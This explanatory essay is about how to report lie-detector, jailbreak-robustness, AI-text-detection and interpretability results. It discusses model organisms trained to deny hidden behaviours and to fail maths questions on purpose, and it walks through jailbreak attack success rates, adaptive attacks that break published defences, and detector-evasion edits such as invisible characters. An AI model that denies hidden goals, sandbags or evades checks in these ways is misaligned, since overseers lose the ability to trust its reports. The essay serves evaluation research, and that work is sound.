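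A report also needs to state the judge's cut-off. Cooney and colleagues picked 8 by hand, without tuning it on validation data. Their prompt describes grades of 6 and 7 as "quite likely lying", so someone else could reasonably have counted those as lies and reported a different balanced accuracy for the same grades.

The paper gives numerical precision only in the models' names. Six of the 32 names end in "FP8", an 8-bit number format. Rounding may well make little difference, but readers can't check this because the paper doesn't compare any model at two precisions.

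### Prompted lies and trained lies

How a model came to lie can matter more than which model it is. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours, in four steps:

1. Write a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately failing maths questions asked in English.
2. Collect the model's reasoning and replies under that prompt.
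3. Have GPT-5.5 make small corrections to them.
4. Train the model on the corrected text without the system prompt.

The finished organism acknowledges the behaviour in its reasoning but denies it in its reply. The detectors had to distinguish these denials from honest answers to similar questions about behaviours the organism doesn't have.

All three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse than on prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for DYL, and from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, for Unrelated Questions. The AUROC of Unrelated Questions also fell, from 0.93 to 0.62, so moving its threshold wouldn't have restored its earlier accuracy.

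The paper doesn't make clear which models the starting medians describe. In one place it attributes them to the organisms' two base models, but its per-model table contradicts this. DYL scored 0.93 and 0.88 on those models, so its median can't be 0.81. Unrelated Questions scored 0.76 and 0.80, which rules out its median of 0.85. The medians may instead come from prompting the organisms themselves to lie. All three detectors lose accuracy either way, but DYL's loss would be about 0.25 if measured from the base models' scores, instead of 0.16 from the reported median.

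Something other than training could have caused the drop, since the organisms also lie about different things. To separate the two possible causes, the team used a system prompt alone to produce one of the hidden behaviours in Qwen 3.5 27B, in which the model believes it knows the user's gender and denies it. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still scored at chance (0.50 and 0.51), so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from training. DYL scored 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that training caused its decline. This is only one behaviour in one model, but it shows why a report should state what the model lied about and whether a prompt or training made it lie.

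### Why the judge did so well

The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the same organisms, but the way the team verified its test cases favours the judge. To make sure that an organism was lying, the team kept a reply only if its reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that same reasoning.

Suppose an organism lies 100 times and mentions its hidden belief in the reasoning for 60 of those lies. A judge that catches 54 of the 60 and none of the other 40 has a TPR of 54%. If the researchers discard the 40 lies for lack of evidence, the measured TPR is 90%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the effect is in the real test.)

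Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the result partly an artefact. The organisms had also learned to describe their hidden behaviour in their reasoning, and nobody had trained them to hide it there. The 0.82 is therefore a fair estimate for lies that a model reasons about openly, but it is probably too high for lies in general.

### When is a false statement a lie?

The filter was there because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. A model that gives a wrong date may be mistaken, and a model trained to call the sky green may now believe it or may just have learned to produce those words. A lie detector that does not flag these statements is right, but it will appear to have missed lies if the dataset labels every false statement as a lie.

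Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways the usual labels can be wrong.

A deceptive act may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any theory of what they believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably similar, since it has learned a response to a name and may not aim to mislead anyone. We can test whether an act is a reflex by changing the circumstances, because a reflex continues when it no longer serves a purpose, whereas a poker player stops bluffing an opponent who can see the cards.

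The model may also be role-playing. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a denial and stage directions about its posture and adrenaline. MASK would label this dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and writing a liar's dialogue in fiction isn't lying. When the team asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

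Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise, but it almost always dropped its MASK roles when told to stop role-playing. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, it would be a mistake to label "I am Qwen" a lie in a dataset just because Gemini normally gives another name.

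Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it has that belief lets us predict what it will do. This definition makes belief testable even in language models, which some might say have no beliefs to get wrong. The test is harder for a chatbot than for an animal. We can usually guess that a dog wants food and infer from its actions where it thinks the food is. With a chatbot, we know neither its goals nor its beliefs, and because it only talks, we have no separate actions to compare with its words.

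### Remedies and their limits

Verifying beliefs is also circular, because to label a statement a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that researchers can already detect with some method, and it leaves out the most thoroughly hidden ones. The judge's 0.82 is one result of this.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find none sufficient alone:

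- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** They are easier to produce, but the label still depends on what the model believes.
- **Take labels from the chain of thought.** This works well when a model writes out its intention to deceive. But every lie in the test set is then a written-out one, so the results can't show whether the detector would catch any others.
- **Train a known belief into the model.** Researchers still have to check whether the model adopted the belief, with the same methods that they would use on any other model.
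- **Study agents that act.** An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence of deception, but messy real behaviour also has more innocent explanations.
- **Hope that detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones.** They might, but nobody can confirm it without verified examples of strategic lies.

Cooney and colleagues combined the second and third and added a check that seems to me the most useful part. If training has instilled a belief, it should affect tasks where nobody asks about it. They asked the organism that believes the user is a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. On new tasks of this kind, the gender organisms acted on the belief 60% of the time for Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% for Qwen 3.6 27B. An earlier published organism, also meant to believe the user is a woman, assumed the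 user was a man 23% of the time.

Asking a model directly about hidden behaviours takes fewer resources, but the reliability of the answers depends on the model. On 17.5% to 20% of questions, Llama 3.3 70B, the base of many earlier model organisms, gave answers admitting to hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it. The two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

A report can avoid much of the difficulty by using labels that describe what it measured. Anyone can check whether a response "contradicts the model's answer under a neutral prompt". Calling the response a "lie" also requires evidence that the model believed otherwise at the time, and the report should give that evidence for each dataset.

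### Errors in the labels

Even a sensible labelling rule can depend on bad data. The Harm Pressure dataset contains multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects such as virology. If a model picks the right answer under several harmless phrasings but a wrong one when the user appears to have harmful plans, the dataset labels the wrong answer a lie.

Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answer key for all the samples from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the key for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If all of these labels were wrong, they would badly distort the results. Let a be the share of "lie" labels that are wrong and b the share of "honest" labels that are wrong, and assume that the detector does equally well on mislabelled samples. Then:

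- Measured TPR = (1 − a) × TPR + a × FPR
- Measured FPR = (1 − b) × FPR + b × TPR
- Measured balanced accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (balanced accuracy − 0.5)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.13, a perfect detector would have a measured balanced accuracy of 0.77, and one with a true balanced accuracy of 0.85 would score 0.69.

This is close to a worst case. A wrong answer key doesn't necessarily make a label wrong, because lying depends on what the model believes. If Llama shares the key's mistake and then gives a different answer under pressure, it is still contradicting its own belief. The wrong labels come from ambiguous questions, where a model may switch between two defensible answers without lying. The checking model also makes mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the errors affect published results.

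Readers can't tell from the dataset's name alone whether they should worry. Another team built its own version of Harm Pressure with a different model, and the same kind of audit flagged 15 of its questions as ambiguous and only one label as incorrect, a label that Cooney and colleagues think is right. The original dataset has also changed. Its creators have toned down the prompts since the early version that Smith and colleagues examined, in which the user says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter to those prompts and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which doesn't look like an attempt to deceive.

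### What counts as AI-generated text

People often write with a language model, and whether the resulting text is "AI-generated" depends on what the label is for. If a student writes an essay and has a model polish every sentence, most of the final words may come from the model. The essay would then break a rule against machine-written words, but not a rule that allows language editing.

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven meanings of "AI text". Three depend on who produced the words, with one judging the whole document, one alternating passages and one each sentence. Two count only AI sentences that break a rule about their content or about what the writer asked the model to do. The last two depend on whether the wording resembles human writing in general or a particular author's writing.

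To compare these meanings on the same texts, the team had 99 people write in an editor with a built-in language model. The editor recorded every edit, prompt and response, so we know where each word came from. The team discarded any text with more than 60 characters pasted from elsewhere, and kept 362 of 452 texts.

They then scored Pangram against five sets of labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR, and the best possible score is 1.

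| What counts as AI | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half its tokens from a model | 0.932 | 15.5% |
| A sentence with at least half its tokens from a model | 0.850 | 33.5% |
| Wording whose two-word sequences are absent from a set of human texts | 0.743 | 41.9% |
| An AI sentence that answers the task or adds a key idea | 0.436 | 56.1% |
| An AI sentence that the writer requested for anything but polishing | 0.250 | 60.1% |

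Pangram performs very well in the first row and very poorly in the last, although the texts are the same. Part of the decline in F1 comes from the smaller share of positive items, which lowers precision for any detector. But the FPR also rises, because Pangram flags polished sentences that the last rule permits. Pangram's only input is the finished text, so it can't take into account what the writer asked for. The 0.250 therefore mainly shows that a university with such a rule needs other evidence.

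Another language model, GPT-5.4-nano, produced the labels in the last two rows. Its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 sentences (F1 between 0.89 and 0.93), but some of the measured errors will be errors in the labels.

Even the first row depends on using one half as the cut-off. For a simple detector based on word probabilities, moving the cut-off between 10% and 50% changed F1 by at least 0.07 on every dataset tested, and by as much as 0.8 on one where few texts are more than 40% AI-written. Two well-known datasets, DetectRL and Mixset, label every document that a model has edited as AI. Some of these documents contain none of the model's words in their final text, yet a detector that classifies them as human is marked wrong.

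### How detection rates age

Even a complete description becomes dated, because new text generators keep appearing. Nakajima and Mizuno's labels are as reliable as labels for text can be. Their human abstracts date from 2009 to 2018, and a model produced their AI abstracts as full rewrites from a bullet-point summary, so any change in detection between versions comes from the models.

They simulated an institution that trains its detector on all of a vendor's earlier models and then applies it to rewrites by a new one, with the threshold set for a 1% FPR each time. For 18 of 20 new versions, the detector still caught more than 85% of rewrites, including 99.2% of those by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The two exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Meta's next model, Muse-Glimmer, at the 3.8% given earlier.

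The time between two models' releases is a poor guide to whether a detector trained on one will catch text from the other. A detector trained only on Qwen2.5, from September 2024, caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8, from August 2026, but one trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model. Detectors trained on the three newest OpenAI models also caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so retraining a detector only on new models can make it miss text from older ones.

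Differences in vocabulary predict these failures much better. For each pair of models, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each word appeared in the rewrites, using a standard distance between distributions. The greater the distance, the worse a detector trained on one model did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two models farthest from their nearest predecessors. The correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures, but an institution could measure the distance as soon as it had a sample of a new model's writing and retest its detector if the distance was large.

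Pangram's results vary just as much. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, but its miss rate had no significant correlation with the generators' release dates. New generators can't raise its very low FPR, which depends only on human text, so a buyer who checks only the FPR wouldn't notice if the product stopped catching the newest model. A report of a detection rate needs to list the generators tested and give the date of the test. A rate for "AI text" averaged over 23 models reveals little about the one people are using now.

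## How should a robustness result be reported?

A robustness result describes how well a model or detector works while someone is trying to defeat it. For a model that should refuse harmful requests, the usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks or of attack goals that a judge (a person, a program or another model) counts as successful. For a detector of AI-written text, the usual figures are the TPR and FPR on edited text. These figures all depend on how hard the attacker tried, so an ASR of 3% is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

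### The threat model

Security researchers call that description a threat model. For a robustness test it should cover at least five things:

- Who attacks, and what they want. A student disguising an essay and a criminal after dangerous instructions will put in different amounts of effort.
- What the attacker knows. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, attackers who see its output probabilities, and attackers who see only its replies.
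- How many tries the attacker gets, and whether they can learn from the failures.
- Which version of the model, and of any detector in front of it, was the target.
- Who judges success, and by what rule.

It also matters whether the attack has to beat the detector alone or the whole system. The model may still refuse a prompt that a jailbreak detector misses, so the detector's miss rate is not the same as the attack success rate (ASR).

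Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a more formal version. Their threat model specifies a criterion for success, a distribution of possible attacker goals, and the conditions under which attackers work. The goals are easy to overlook. For example, a widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. One clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. The study that introduced the set reported success rates of 31% to 52% with no attack, and some of those "successes" must be reasonable answers to acceptable requests.

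### When two ASRs can be compared

Suppose one jailbreak method has an attack success rate (ASR) of 65% and another has 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this is evidence about which method is better only if the comparison has what they call conceptual coherence and measurement validity. For conceptual coherence, the two figures must estimate quantities worth comparing. For measurement validity, each figure must estimate its quantity accurately.

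They compare this with medicine, where nobody would call a new drug better than an old one just because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old drug's three-year rate. A larger sample would make both rates more precise, but they would still cover different lengths of time.

Jailbreak studies often compare success rates for methods that were allowed different numbers of responses per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established rival. The rival got one final response per request, while the new method got 392 and counted as successful if the one a scoring model picked passed the judge. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

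### Counting the tries

The arithmetic behind that 98% is simple. If each try on a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 2%, the chance that at least one of K = 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or 63.6%. A report could therefore truthfully give the attack success rate (ASR) of the same attack on the same model as 2% or as 63.6%.

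The 50-try success rate depends on how the chances of success are spread across goals, as well as on the single-try average. Suppose half the goals have a 4% chance per try and the other half have no chance. The single-try average is 2%, and the 50-try rate is half of 1 − 0.96^50, or 43.5%. If instead 2% of the goals succeed every time and the rest never do, the 50-try rate is also 2%. A single-try rate of 2% is therefore compatible with any 50-try rate from 2% to 63.6%.

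Chouldechova and colleagues saw this happen in a real model. They ran 100 harmful requests on Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, collecting 49 responses to each request in each setting, or 240,100 responses per model. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of individual responses that succeeded stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the sampling became more random.

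This happened because randomness spread the successes across more requests. At low temperatures, a request tended to either succeed or fail nearly every time, so repeating it made little difference. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average success rate hardly changed, but many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

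An earlier study concluded that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. On this evidence, much of the apparent effect came from counting the best of many tries. That doesn't fully explain the effect for every model, because the single-response rate of the 7-billion-parameter version did rise noticeably with temperature.

Repeating a request can therefore work nearly as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests mentioned above, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an ASR of 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and some of the requests were harmless anyway. Still, the original study compared its attacks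 with a baseline of one try per request, when a fair baseline would allow as many tries as the attack.

The arrangement of the tries can matter as well as their number. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two published attacks on the model Vicuna with 50 requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. DeepInception had an attack success rate (ASR) of 32% with one response per request, while a rewriting attack had 64% with up to 25 responses from five separate searches. When both were allowed at most five responses, which left the rewriting attack with a single search, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack lost both responses and starting points, so the experiment can't show which loss lowered its ASR more. The team also ran each arrangement only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

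### One name for several rates

Researchers use "ASR" for all of the following:

| What counts as a success | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|
| Each response that the judge flags, out of all responses | Extra tries don't raise it |
| Each goal with at least one success in N tries | Rises with N |
| Each goal that at least one of several attacks achieves | Rises with the number of attacks |
| Each goal that the single best attack achieves | Also rises with the number of attacks, but more slowly |
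| Each goal where the attack keeps working when repeated | Falls as the number of repeats rises |

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) presents the first three side by side. The third and fourth are easy to confuse, and Chouldechova and colleagues found studies using "Top-1" for both. If one attack works on half the goals and another works on the other half, the best single attack has an ASR of 50%, but the two combined have an ASR of 100%.

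The last rule, which counts a prompt only if it succeeds in every repeat, is the strictest. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that the attack success rate (ASR) can drop sharply when the number of repeat evaluations rises from one to ten, because prompts that had passed by chance no longer count. A prompt that works 80% of the time would succeed in all ten repeats only 11% of the time. This rule is useful for testing whether an attack is dependable, but would be a poor choice for a company worried about even a single leak.

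*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the first rule and compares the result with a baseline, the share of violating responses to the same requests without an attack. The baseline is essential because if a model already answers 20% of the requests without an attack, an ASR of 25% means the attack added only five percentage points.

### When the judge is wrong

An ASR is a count of verdicts, so it includes the judge's mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, and let TPR and FPR now describe the judge, with a successful attack as the positive item. For single tries, the expected ASR is:

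TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

This is the formula for the flagged share from the discussion of prevalence, and it has the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model's replies, and 90% and 30% on the second's. The second model looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to call its replies harmful.

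Using the same judge for both models doesn't make a comparison fair, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite published results in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

Nguyen and colleagues found the most dramatic disagreement with an attack that translates requests into less common languages. They scored it on 50 requests to each of three models:

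- A keyword judge, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave 144 of 150, or 96.0%.
- A classifier trained on human preferences gave 94 of 150, or 62.7%.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was, gave 4 of 150, or 2.7%.

The attack ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The team read 50 of the final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

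The judges differ in what they react to, so the others aren't simply stricter versions of the keyword judge. On another attack, the classifier's score was 0 of 150 and Qwen3's was 56 of 150. Disagreement alone can't show which judge is right, so people have to label a sample of replies, which should cover every model and attack in the comparison.

Repeated tries make false positives much more likely. If a model never complies with harmful requests but the judge wrongly calls 1% of its replies harmful, 50 tries will produce at least one false success on 39.5% of goals, assuming the errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. On single tries, the ASR had been 0% under every judge. With 100 tries, it was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One of the researchers read the replies and, using informal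 criteria, put the rate at about 42%. Some of the successes were incoherent text containing words from the request, but the model did seem to give real help on a good share of requests it had refused the first time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has better evidence on how often automated judges are wrong. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, taken from four open models under five kinds of attack. They considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently because two percentages were swapped. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

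The title overstates the result. The near-chance accuracy applies only to responses that the first judge had flagged as harmful, correctly or not. Few of these were plain refusals, which are easy to judge, because the first judge rarely flagged them. Nobody labelled the responses it did not flag, so the audit also can't show how many harmful ones that judge missed.

The audit corrects each attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack based on mass repetition from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction is rough because precision is measured per response and ASR per goal. At 22% precision, a single flagged response is probably a false alarm, but five flagged responses to the same goal would include at least one real success 71% of the time if the errors were independent.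 *A Coin Flip for Safety* sensibly recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

An attack can also overfit to the judge that scores it. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that Qwen3-30B helped construct or guide two of their attacks and then scored the results. This resembles choosing a threshold on the evaluation set, since the search may settle on responses that that judge scores incorrectly. Using a separate judge for the final score avoids the problem.

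### Editing human text too

Tests of AI-text detectors also involve an attacker, usually someone who edits machine-written text to make it look human. The standard test compares the edited machine text with unedited human text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, argue that this leaves out half the problem, because people also run their own writing through grammar checkers, paraphrasers and formatting tools. If an edit makes all text look machine-written, the detector appears to improve on the standard test.

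They applied the same edits to both kinds of text and ran nine detectors on two public collections, RAID and DetectRL. For each collection, the procedure was:

1. Take 1,440 unedited human texts and split them into two halves of 720.
2. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores in the first half.
3. Check the FPR on the second half.
4. Keep that threshold and apply it to the machine texts and to edited versions of all the texts.

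On RAID, the detector Binoculars flagged 6 of the 720 held-out human texts (0.8%) and 531 of 720 machine texts (74%) at the threshold. Two measures show how the edits changed its results. "One-sided" AUROC compares edited machine text with untouched human text, and "two-sided" AUROC compares edited machine text with edited human text.

| Edit | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC |
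|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 74% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 14% | 68% | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Synonyms | 0% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Look-alike characters | 0% | 16% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Invisible characters | 62% | 80% | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Binoculars flagged 886 of the 1,440 human texts edited with invisible characters, even though its one-sided AUROC for that edit was almost perfect. A log-likelihood detector like the one described earlier had a one-sided AUROC of 0.996 for the same edit, but it flagged 98% of human texts and 95% of machine texts, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart.

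Across both collections, the one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and edit, but none of those gains was significant in the two-sided test. Fast-DetectGPT ranked unedited text better with a larger pair of language models than with a small pair, but the larger pair did not protect it against edits. With that pair, it flagged 2% of human texts before invisible characters were added and 99.9% afterward.

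The synonym row shows the opposite error. Its one-sided AUROC fell to 0.67 because the edit makes machine text look more human. The edit also makes human text look more human, but less so, and the two-sided AUROC was 0.80, which means the detector could still largely rank machine text above human text. However, it caught only 30% of machine texts at its existing threshold, so a report needs the TPR and FPR as well as either AUROC.

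Half of the edited human texts were made from texts also used to set the threshold. This is a small flaw, and it can't explain a jump from 0.8% to 62%.

A more serious objection is that honest writers rarely have invisible characters in their text, while someone evading a detector may add them on purpose. The 62% is the FPR among human texts with this edit, not the share of all innocent people who will be accused. If 1% of honest texts contained such characters, Binoculars' overall FPR would rise from 0.8% to about 1.4%. Paraphrasing tools are probably much more common than invisible characters among honest writers, so the 14% in the paraphrasing row could matter more in practice. A one-sided test is fine for a population where only cheats edit their text, provided the report says so.

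Reports also need to state whether the text was cleaned before scoring, because two teams could get opposite results for the same detector and the same edit if only one of them cleaned the text. Stripping out invisible characters restored 97% of the affected RAID texts exactly and brought the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate back from 98% to 1%. Cleaning can't undo synonym substitutions in this way.

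### Frozen and refitted thresholds

Shill and Nandi fixed their thresholds before making any edits. Choosing a new threshold for each kind of edit can give very different results.

Suppose the scores of human texts are normally distributed around 0 and those of machine texts around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%. Now an edit raises every score by 2:

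| | Before the edit | After, threshold frozen | After, threshold refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts flagged | 1% | 37% | 1% |
| Machine texts flagged | 75% | 99.6% | 75% |

When the threshold is frozen, the edit leads to false accusations against more than a third of the people whose text contains it. Refitting the threshold hides this effect, and so does reporting only the two-sided AUROC, which is 0.98 both before and after the edit.

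According to Shill and Nandi, DetectRL's own evaluation refits the threshold for every condition, choosing the one with the best Youden index on the evaluation set. Fitting and testing on the same data introduces bias. Refitting also makes it impossible to see an edit raise the FPR, because the threshold moves with the scores.

Results with frozen thresholds show how a detector would perform at an institution that set it up last year and doesn't know that people have started to use a new tool. That is the usual situation, so these should be the main results. Refitting shows whether the scores still contain enough information for a better threshold to help. An institution can act on that finding only if it can collect human texts with the same edit, and even then it will need one threshold for both edited and unedited texts unless it can tell them apart. A report that gives refitted results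 should name the data used for refitting and give the frozen results next to them.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All the edits and most of the attacks described so far were chosen without regard to the particular defence. A real attacker who fails will usually try another approach. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

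A low attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of prompts should not be treated as proof of security. Fixed sets often consist of prompts that worked on older models, and a developer can block all of them without making new attacks any harder. Their contents can also leak into training data, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that the same benchmark, run in the same way, may then no longer measure the same thing.

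But the result of an adaptive test, unlike that of a fixed set, depends on the attackers' skill and patience. If one team breaks defence A on 95% of goals and another team breaks defence B on 60%, B may be stronger or may have faced a weaker team. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences, since they followed each original paper's evaluation. A fixed set gives every system the same prompts, and anyone can run them again later. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps the ASR partly to allow comparison with earlier work, though it notes that a single value may reflect only one configuration of an attack.

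The two kinds of test therefore support different claims:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Low ASR on a fixed set | The system blocks these attacks |
| Lower ASR than another system on the same fixed set | It blocks more of these attacks, if the judge treats both systems alike |
| High ASR in either kind of test | Attackers with the stated access and budget can get through |
| Low ASR in an adaptive test | This team failed with this budget |

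A developer checking that an update hasn't broken an existing safeguard needs the fixed set, while anyone claiming that a defence will stop determined attackers needs an adaptive test. As the last row of the table shows, even a good result on an adaptive test depends on who attempted the attacks. The report should therefore describe what the attacking team tried, how long it spent and whether it knew how the defence worked.

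A single confirmed success is enough to show that a defence can be broken. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of attacks from their argument because it involves no rate and no comparison. Rates are for measuring how well a defence holds up, but final attack success rates after almost unlimited effort can hide real differences. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, and they left open how hard it was to break. If two defences both end up at 90%, but one falls after three tries and the other after 3,000, a service that can suspend accounts would find the second far more useful.

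Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of goals achieved against the number of tries, which would show this difference. The curve also helps readers compare studies that stopped at different points, since they can read both attack success rates at the same number of tries. They should still check how much computation each try took, because one attack may need a single reply from the model while another runs thousands of calculations before it sends anything.

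## What evidence does an interpretability claim need?

The evidence an interpretability claim needs depends on how strong the claim is. A very accurate probe can show that a model's activations contain some piece of information, but it is weak evidence about how the model produces a behaviour.

### Four claims about one model

Take an invented language model that completes "I live in Denver. My thermometer shows the temperature in degrees" with "Fahrenheit". If the prompt mentions Madrid instead, it answers "Celsius". Researchers could make any of these claims about the model, from weakest to strongest:

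1. The activations in layer 12 contain the information that the user lives in the United States.
2. A signal in layer 12 is strong when the model answers "Fahrenheit" and weak when it answers "Celsius".
3. Changing that signal changes the unit.
4. Five particular attention heads are how the model chooses the unit. (An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.)

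To show that the information is present, the team trains a probe on prompts about some cities and tests it on prompts about others. If the probe is right 97% of the time, the information is there, though the team should also check how well a probe does on an untrained network. But the model has just read the word "Denver", and a network can hold a lot of information it never uses, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the user's location affects the answer.

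To show that the signal tracks the behaviour, the team needs prompts in which the user's unit differs from the one their location suggests, such as a prompt from a chemist in Denver who works in Celsius. If the signal stays strong for the chemist, it tracks the location and not the unit. Even a perfect match between signal and behaviour wouldn't show that the signal causes the answer, because something else, such as American spelling, might produce both. Similarly, Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that knowing which tokens an attention head attends to is necessary but not sufficient for establishing its function.

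A causal claim needs an intervention. The team sets the signal in a Denver prompt to its Madrid value, leaves the text alone, and sees whether the answer becomes "Celsius". It should also make equally large changes in other directions, because a big enough disturbance will change almost any output. If only the chosen direction changes the answer to "Celsius", the signal can affect the unit, but the model may not normally rely on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which patching a direction had the expected effect although the behaviour may not depend on that direction. If the intervention has no effect, the model may still use the signal, because another component may carry the same information.

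The claim about the five heads needs the most evidence. The team has to show that the five heads can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model, that nothing important is missing from the list, and that each head contributes. It also has to show that its tests would have given different results if the model worked in some other way.

Evidence from one model may not apply to others. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine random seeds for each size. These heads emerged at around the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more. A claim that a certain kind of head exists may therefore hold for other models even if a claim about a specific head, such as head 4 in layer 12, does not, so a report should state which kind of claim it makes.

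### Activation patching step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide activation patching, introduced earlier, into three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Denver prompt, and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the Madrid prompt.
3. In the patched run, it processes the Madrid prompt again, but the researchers replace one component's activation with the stored one from Denver.

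They then measure how far the patch moves the answer back towards "Fahrenheit". A common measure is the logit difference (LD), where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before it converts scores to probabilities:

LD = logit(Fahrenheit) − logit(Celsius)

The patch changes this measure by LD(patched) − LD(corrupted). Dividing by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives the share of the behaviour that the patch restores:

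Share restored = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

With invented numbers for two heads, the results might be:

| Run | Fahrenheit logit | Celsius logit | LD | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Denver) | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Corrupted (Madrid) | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0% |
| Madrid, with head A from Denver | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
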